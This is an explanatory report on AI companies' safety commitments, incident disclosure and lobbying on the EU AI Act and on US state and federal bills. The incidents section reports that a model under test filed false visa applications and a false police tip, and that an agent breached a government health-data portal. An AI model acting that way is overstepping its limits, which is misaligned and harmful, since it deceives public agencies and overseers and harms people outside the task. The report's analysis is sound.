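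A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the study measured what companies disclosed, not what they did. Companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security might not disclose it. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, in many cases because their models made neither. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, since a company may already have been doing all of this. Wang and colleagues partly blame the government for writing vague commitments and setting up no way to check them.

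### Promises that changed

The next promises were more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Each company would define in its framework the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

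Most leading developers published something on time, but the documents varied. xAI put out a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, promised a revised version within three months, and took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the commitments' wording was loose enough for both sides to argue their case.

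The larger weakness is that the companies write the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The following month Anthropic narrowed its rules against theft, so that they no longer covered some insiders, days before it released the first model they applied to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy, to stop training more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

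Kaplan's reason for dropping the promise is again the prisoner's dilemma, and it may be a good one. But the 2023 promise was valuable to officials because it seemed to hold whatever competitors did. Less than a year before Anthropic dropped it, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "our commitments have held up pretty well" and compared them favourably with those of other companies. Between that statement and the reversal, Redwood listed misconceptions that Anthropic's leaders had failed to correct, including the belief that the company's policy would keep it from imposing large risks.

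The policy may change again soon. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the prospectus, as amended in early November, says Anthropic could imminently reach what its policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI, based on internal estimates and on models it expects to build. The prospectus also warns investors that the data arrive late, so Anthropic might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. Anthropic says it is considering an update that would keep humans in charge of developing its models. This would make the policy stricter, but Anthropic would again be changing its rules just as they began to matter.

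Other companies have changed their minds too. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it then had on controlling superintelligent AI, and disbanded the team responsible ten months later. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised share. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that Meta was committed to open-source AI, and a year later wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released. Some safety researchers welcomed Meta's change, but an official who had relied on the earlier commitment would still have been wrong about what the company would do.

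### Incidents that came to light late

A company's candour matters most when something has gone wrong and officials have no other way of finding out. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI's executives told staff that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. In May Altman testified to the Senate about the dangers of AI. The public learned of the break-in from the New York Times in July 2024.

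Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that a model Anthropic was testing submitted false visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Another submission gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The State Department processed none of the applications, and nobody had broken into its systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026, told the State Department on 8 October and the White House's AI task force on 9 October, and published a report that evening.

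The White House lunch took place in between, on 29 September. Axios reported on 24 October that officials were complaining that Anthropic had attended without mentioning the incidents. The complaint is fair if Amodei knew about them by then, but "late September" could mean a week before the lunch or the day after it, and a company needs time to work out what its model did. Amodei also had enemies in Washington. Two days before the event, *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) described a briefing that his critics had designed to make him look bad to the president. Anthropic told the task force that the activity was over and that nothing similar was going on.

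One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to the publication Information Age.

Anthropic took months to report its model's visa applications mostly because it did not know about them, rather than because it kept quiet. More than four months passed between the first application and the discovery, and about two weeks at most between the discovery and the report. This reflects better on the company's honesty than on its monitoring. On 23 September, Amodei had told the UN Security Council that Anthropic had the industry's best record of preventing serious risks. He may well have believed it, but by then the model had filed all twenty applications.

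The White House responded by announcing that AI companies must report such incidents at once. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force said. Curi and colleagues note that it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

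## Do the companies lobby for what their chief executives say in public?

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the most powerful AI models should need a licence. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that its own models should stay out of the strictest category of the EU's draft AI Act. Someone could defend both positions at once, but outsiders could not compare them until a journalist obtained the paper.

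Chief executives mostly talk about principles, while their policy staff work on the wording of bills, which determines what a company has to do. The staff do this in letters and meetings that get far less attention.

### What would count as a contradiction

A person can want more regulation and still oppose a particular bill because it covers the wrong models or gives power to the wrong agency, so a single letter of opposition is weak evidence that a chief executive did not mean what he said in public. Suppose a company that wants safety rules would object to half of the bills it sees, and one that only wants to look responsible would object to nine in ten. Opposing one bill would then multiply the odds of bad faith by 1.8, and opposing five in a row would multiply them by about 19.

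That second figure holds only if the five objections are independent. A company that sincerely believes only national governments should regulate AI will oppose five state bills for the same reason.

The clearest sign of bad faith would be a company opposing every binding version of a rule that its chief executive has praised. Other signs would be objections that name no clause, new objections whenever legislators meet the old ones, and counter-proposals that always leave compliance voluntary. This test applies only to executives who have praised a rule. For someone like Zuckerberg, who thinks existing incentives are enough, the fair equivalent is to ask whether his company supports those incentives when a legislature tries to strengthen them.

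### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep detailed records, allow for human oversight and assess each system before selling it. In 2022, European legislators were considering an amendment that would have extended the category to systems that generate text or pictures people could mistake for human work. The amendment would have covered GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E.

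That September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper in which it described releasing products with tight restrictions and loosening them slowly, and argued against the amendment. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote (quoted in Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*), although customers could put it to high-risk uses. On this view, the heavy duties should fall on those customers. Google and Microsoft made much the same case to Brussels.

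OpenAI got most of what it wanted. By April 2023, Parliament's negotiators had deleted the entry that classed general-purpose AI as high-risk, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Their draft gave "foundation models" a separate category with lighter duties, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* says OpenAI had encouraged. The final Act of 2024 was tougher on the largest models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes two tiers, with extra obligations for the most capable models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence.

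Days after asking the US Senate for strict rules, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, and then withdrew the threat. The following month, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published OpenAI's white paper, which TIME had obtained through a freedom of information request.

OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that it had described how it released systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft on that basis. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought the company's message to officials was "trust us to self-regulate", according to International Business Times. Both accounts have some merit. Altman's proposed licence was meant for models above a capability threshold, and GPT-3 almost certainly fell below it, so he could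 oppose the amendment without contradicting himself. But nothing in the white paper suggested that the company wanted governments to license anything.

### The companies that signed Europe's code

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice on how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies could choose whether to sign the code, but the duties applied either way.

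OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, though Google warned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

All of this fits what the chief executives had said. Signatories to the safety chapter commit to risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each called for these in some form, and Zuckerberg had not. Musk has worried about AI for over a decade but dislikes most other regulation. Signing was only a small burden, though. The duties were already law, the signatories were already doing much of the work, and they could expect easier dealings with the regulator. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across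 Europe* says the company will keep strengthening its compliance as the Act comes into force, which it would have to do anyway.

### SB 1047

A better test came in California in 2024, where the outcome was still open. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

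OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI should be regulated federally because of its importance to national security. Wiener replied that the letter criticised none of the bill's provisions. He agreed that Congress ought to act but doubted that it would. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it.

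OpenAI's requests to Congress at the time are one way to check whether Kwon was sincere. Three weeks before his letter, the company had endorsed three Senate bills. One would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, so that it could develop voluntary standards and tests. None of the three would have required a company to test a model before release. So OpenAI told California to wait for federal legislation, but the federal bills it supported would not have done what California's bill would.

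Anthropic said in July that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the bill to drop a planned state agency and to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. But a year earlier Amodei had asked the US Senate for safety tests before release, which would require the kind of advance enforcement Anthropic now opposed. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too young for a state to prescribe good methods.

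The legislature made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then only half endorsed it. But Anthropic did not respond to the changes with a new set of objections, as a company looking for an excuse to oppose the bill might have done.

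Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk wrote that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it, although it would have covered xAI too. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The new bill left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of care. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company was already publishing most of what the law requires, so SB 53 required less new work from it than SB 1047 would have.

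OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor openly fought it. In August, Lehane had written to Newsom that California should treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or an agreement to have a federal agency test its models. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let them replace a legal duty with a voluntary commitment, because the federal agreements were not mandatory. The final law allows California to accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, which gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal policy, and Meta called it a positive step. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners include Google, had opposed it.

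New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried publicly that smaller companies might face huge fines for technical breaches. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, said Clark was wrong because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta, campaigned against the bill.

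Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of its text with wording close to that of California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended act and also asked for a federal law.

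Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The companies whose chief executives called for regulation came to support such laws, though OpenAI did so late. Neither company publicly supported New York's original ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks, although Amodei asked for a similar power to block releases a year later.

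### Relief from state laws

OpenAI and Google also sought federal protection from state AI laws in March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give federal experts access to their models and receive, among other things, relief from state rules. It had counted 781 state AI bills that year. Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Anthropic asked for more government testing and tighter chip export controls, but not for preemption.

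OpenAI's record is weakest on the question of federal and state rules. Kwon had told California that the federal government should make the rules. Seven months later, the company asked the federal government to override state rules and proposed only a voluntary scheme in their place. If both requests had succeeded, no American law would have required frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks.

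However, Altman had by then changed his public position to match OpenAI's lobbying. In his Senate testimony of May 2025, he rejected prior government approval, in line with OpenAI's submission. An official could have learned what OpenAI wanted in 2025 from that testimony, but would have been misled by Altman's 2023 speech.

Google's case is different because Hassabis has never been in charge of its lobbying. He ran an AI division, while the company's policy staff answer to Pichai. Google opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws after Hassabis signed the extinction statement and before he proposed pre-release tests. He may well have meant what he wrote, but he could not make Google's lobbyists support it.

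In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that Amodei opposed. The ban went further than the companies had asked for, but the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order cannot itself override a state law.

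Supporters of preemption then began to offer federal rules in return. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026 combined federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would also override the three states' frontier laws. A company that backs such a bill may be supporting both preemption and stronger regulation, depending on how strong the federal rules are.

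### The Senate talks of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. By Monday their companies' disagreements in Congress were public again. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might end with the industry policing itself.

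OpenAI's support does not show that Altman was insincere that Saturday. Bullis (2026) noted that week, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, and a company that wants a law quickly has good reason to back whichever talks seem most likely to succeed. But Altman had just agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and self-policing would let each company set its own pace.

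Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, is harsher, saying that OpenAI's policy proposals are vague and that the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Bores has his own reasons to dislike OpenAI, since its president helps fund a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that campaigned against him. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had engaged with both parties, with the administration and with statehouses across the country, which does not really address the charge.

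The record partly supports Bores. OpenAI has wanted a single federal standard since at least 2024, and its 2026 plan would base that standard on state laws but still replace them. Those state laws are binding, however, so OpenAI was asking for much more than the voluntary partnership it sought in 2025.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had the best record of supporting AI legislation until Politico published the company's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. Anthropic first responded that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", its policy plan from June (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But the draft was weaker than Amodei's June essay on at least two points.

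In June, Amodei held up the FAA as an example for AI regulation. The FAA can ground an aircraft immediately by emergency order, and the owner appeals afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to win in court before it could block an AI model. Hashim reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model, and would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

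The draft also differed from Amodei's proposal on the status of the evaluators. Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect the private organisations that would test models. Under the draft, they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and they could certify themselves. AI companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects that auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The draft would not have allowed the department to set standards for evaluators later.

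Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the court procedure to how American law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that such procedures suit ordinary dangers, where one can weigh harms against benefits, but that a model which might escape human control has to be taken down before anyone argues about it. He also noted that workplace officials can get an emergency order without notifying the employer. Cimino conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

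The preemption clauses drew the most attention. The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, including much of the three state laws that Anthropic had supported. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. According to Cimino, Anthropic has said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only with "a very strong federal standard". That position is narrower than Curi's statement that the company had "broadly opposed" preemption. Cimino also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that does not limit regulation somewhere.

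So preemption alone did not make the draft contradict Anthropic's policy, since Amodei had opposed a ban that offered nothing in return and this draft offered federal duties. But the draft did not meet the company's own condition, because a federal standard is hard to call very strong when auditors certify themselves and officials cannot tighten the rules. Calvin also thinks the bill would probably have made it harder for a court to block a model than it is now.

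Some of the criticism was less fair. Many people were shocked at how much potential harm the draft required before the government could block a model, but Anthropic had copied these thresholds from California law, which safety advocates had supported. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Cimino also said that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn the ideas in Amodei's September essay into legal language.

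Within days Anthropic began to retreat. Stanciuc reports that Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough". The revised text would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company is able to shut down its own model. Cimino was also open to new risk thresholds. Anthropic had first presented the bill as the June framework, and was now promising to rewrite it to match that framework better. Curi found that the reversal had made people in Washington trust the company less.

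Amodei proposes much more in his essay of 30 November than the draft contained. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggests letting the government block training as well as releases, and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" that would favour large companies. Within six weeks, Anthropic had faced complaints that it wanted too little regulation and too much. Amodei calls the essay "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and it does not settle questions such as who has to go to court. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws since his September essay.

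The sequence suggests that officials who want to know what a company would accept should give more weight to its draft clauses than to its chief executive's essays. It does not show that Amodei's essays are insincere. Companies often circulate a bill they think can pass, and Anthropic had just spent a summer subject to improvised government orders. But the draft is the clearest case so far of Anthropic asking legislators for less than its chief executive had asked for in public, and the company corrected it only after someone leaked it.

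### Does any company fail the test?

The table shows the companies' positions. A dash means that the company took no clear public position or that its position is not well documented.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label in the EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Opposed | – | Opposed | – | – |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed, with complaints | Refused | Signed the safety chapter |
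| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
| SB 53, 2025 | Sought other ways to comply, welcomed it once signed | Supported | – | Welcomed it once signed | – |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported the amended version | Voiced concerns, supported the amended version | – | Opposed through the AI Alliance | – |
| Preemption, 2025 | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year ban | Asked for it | Lobbied for the ten-year ban | – |
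| Federal legislation, 2026 | Supported the Senate talks | Doubted the Senate talks, circulated its own bill | – | – | – |

No company in the table has opposed every binding version of a rule that its chief executive praised, though OpenAI came closest. Altman praised licences, testing and audits in 2023. The company then opposed the first serious American bill to require audits, without identifying a faulty clause in its letter, and supported only voluntary measures in Washington. But it signed the European code, which applies a binding law on testing, and it has supported binding state laws after they passed. Altman's enthusiasm for licences faded both in his public statements and in the company's lobbying. OpenAI looks more like a company that changes its position with the political climate than one that lies about its position, though an official planning several years ahead may not care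 much about the difference.

Anthropic's lobbying matches Dario Amodei's public statements more closely. The company has supported binding laws before governors signed them, and it opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws when larger companies wanted it. But it tends to ask for softer terms than Amodei's speeches suggest, as it did in July 2024 and again in 2026. An official could reasonably treat Anthropic's support for a bill as informative and its preferred wording as a starting position in a negotiation.

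Google is harder to judge because its lobbying and Hassabis's essays come from different parts of the company. If Congress takes up a bill based on his plan, Google's position on making the tests compulsory will show whether he was speaking for the company. xAI has taken too few positions to judge, although Musk's support for SB 1047 went against his company's short-term interest and gained him little.

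Meta has mostly opposed the laws in the table, but this does not contradict Zuckerberg, who never praised them. His argument against new rules relied partly on companies' liability for harm. SB 1047 would have strengthened that liability for the worst harms, and Meta opposed it, partly because it could have made developers of open-weight models liable for what other people did with them. A company can consistently accept liability for its own mistakes and reject it for misuse by strangers. But misuse by strangers is one of the main ways a public open-weight model could cause a catastrophe, so Zuckerberg's argument is weakest for the kind of model that Meta spent years giving away.

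## By what routes do AI companies influence the rules?

OpenAI's paper for Brussels and Anthropic's draft bill were legal and fairly ordinary ways to influence a rule. Social scientists were studying how such influence works long before AI became a concern.

### Five companies and 340 million people

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in 1971. He concluded that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants and benefits most from it (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

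Suppose a change to one clause of a bill would be worth $1 billion a year to five companies and would cost 340 million Americans $5 each. The public would lose $1.7 billion, more than the companies would gain, so legislators ought to reject the change. But each company would gain $200 million, and could spend $20 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still come out far ahead. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon reading a bill to save $5. Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that small groups are also easier to organise, partly because each member can see whether the others are paying their share. So legislators would hear from five well-prepared companies and almost nobody else.

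Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many lorries tended to allow heavier loads, and states where the railways faced more competition from lorries tended to set lower limits.

Stigler's theory probably works better for the clauses of a bill that few voters will hear about, such as who certifies an auditor, than for issues that already worry voters. Frontier AI fits the theory in that a handful of companies have billions of dollars at stake. But the theory also assumes that the public stays quiet because each person has little to lose, and people who worry about their jobs or electricity bills have more than $5 at stake. In November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

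It also leaves open what the industry will want. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any special rules for AI, and concludes that legislators should mostly rely on existing general law. Relying on existing law would be a poor defence against capture if the companies most wanted to avoid special rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cover both cases by defining capture as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest, whether that policy is too strict, too weak or missing altogether. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to do something sensible has influenced them without capturing them.

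### Facts and flattery

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described information capture in a 2010 article in the Duke Law Journal. When a US agency proposes a rule, it has to respond to every significant comment, or a court may overturn the rule. Comments can be any length, so a company can send in thousands of pages of technical argument that the agency must work through and a small consumer group cannot afford to answer. By the end, the company may be almost the only outsider still taking part.

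Officials dealing with AI have more often had the opposite problem, with companies telling them too little. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Both problems leave officials dependent on the company, which can decide what to explain and when. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", because they know the details and can produce new statistics faster than anyone else. The staffer also recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who knew cybercrime well. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their employer, and Congress had no easy way to tell the two apart.

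In cultural capture, officials come to see things as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak used the idea in 2013 to explain why American financial regulators had been so lenient with banks. He argued that people are more likely to accept a view from someone they identify with, know socially, or admire for their status. An official can be influenced this way without gaining anything or noticing it.

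Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought status mattered most in AI. One described politicians who echo executives' views because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that the people who build AI understand it too well to fear it. Amodei could not easily make that argument, since he builds AI and fears it, but he benefits from the same kind of status when he warns of danger.

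Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official who agrees with Hassabis after a long dinner may have been swayed by his Nobel Prize or by the better argument.

### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes and one of them with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British organisations. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

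The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of them then coded the transcripts independently.

| Route | Interviews that named it, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose the "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
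| Influence through academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Saying little about what data a model was trained on |
| Status | 7 | Politicians seeking the company of famous executives |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund sympathetic candidates |
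| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal guide to AI risk |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |

These numbers reflect what experts were worried about, not how well each route works. The interviewees were shown a list, which made it easier to mention routes they would not have thought of themselves. None of them was lobbying for the companies at the time. The ranking is also nearly three years old. In early 2024, interviewees singled out donations in only four interviews, although a fifth interviewee expected donations to become important, which they did.

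The top result has held up better. Interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies would "set the agenda for regulation", citing Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to publish safety frameworks of roughly that kind. Whether this is capture depends on how good the frameworks are. A legislator who wanted a workable rule quickly might have copied the best existing practice even if no company had contacted her.

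Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared ending up with weak rules or none.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in press reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, bribery, breaking existing laws and sponsoring conferences, and searched for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. To choose these, the team narrowed more than 24,000 search results to Reuters articles with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "antitrust" in the headline, picked out 181 relevant ones by hand, and took a sample.

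Two people independently labelled each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

The final count was 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common kind, followed by evasion of existing laws, such as those on copyright, privacy and competition. In 49 articles someone also offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

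The total is weak evidence of how common capture is, because the researchers chose articles about AI regulation and then looked for capture in them. The results also varied widely by source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, and officials' moves to or from industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers could not count private meetings that the press never reported. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and cannot show that any of these mechanisms changed a rule.

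The study's list is also much broader than Wei and colleagues' definition, which covers only cases that result in bad policy. The list includes promoting AI's abilities without evidence, under "hyping technologies", and playing down harms, under "undermining risks". A researcher using the list could therefore put a warning from Amodei under "hyping technologies" and a reassurance from Huang under "undermining risks". The study is most useful to officials as a checklist of what to watch for.

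### Lobbyists

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the news division of a government watchdog. This was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

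The older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and advertising, and the reports do not show how much it spent on each subject. They list the topics and the offices a company contacted, but not what it asked for. For example, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter and lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department on subjects including chip exports, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It had already spent more in six months than in all of 2025.

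Frontier developers account for a small part of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170% in three years. Only 30% worked for software and services companies. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, media companies, arms manufacturers and others, many of which buy AI or fear it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

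These are small sums for companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres. They would surely spend far more if money alone could win a favourable law. Legislators' time and trust probably limit their influence, and a company with unique information can get a meeting without spending much.

### The 2026 midterms

Companies spent much more on elections. AI developers and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The organisation, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, thinks they were copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections for several years to fend off regulation.

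Most of the money went to two networks with opposite aims, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Stan reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is a major backer. Stan puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. That figure excludes spending by the super PACs Meta created for state elections.

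*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), puts the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Stan's figures for the race are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in his favour. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

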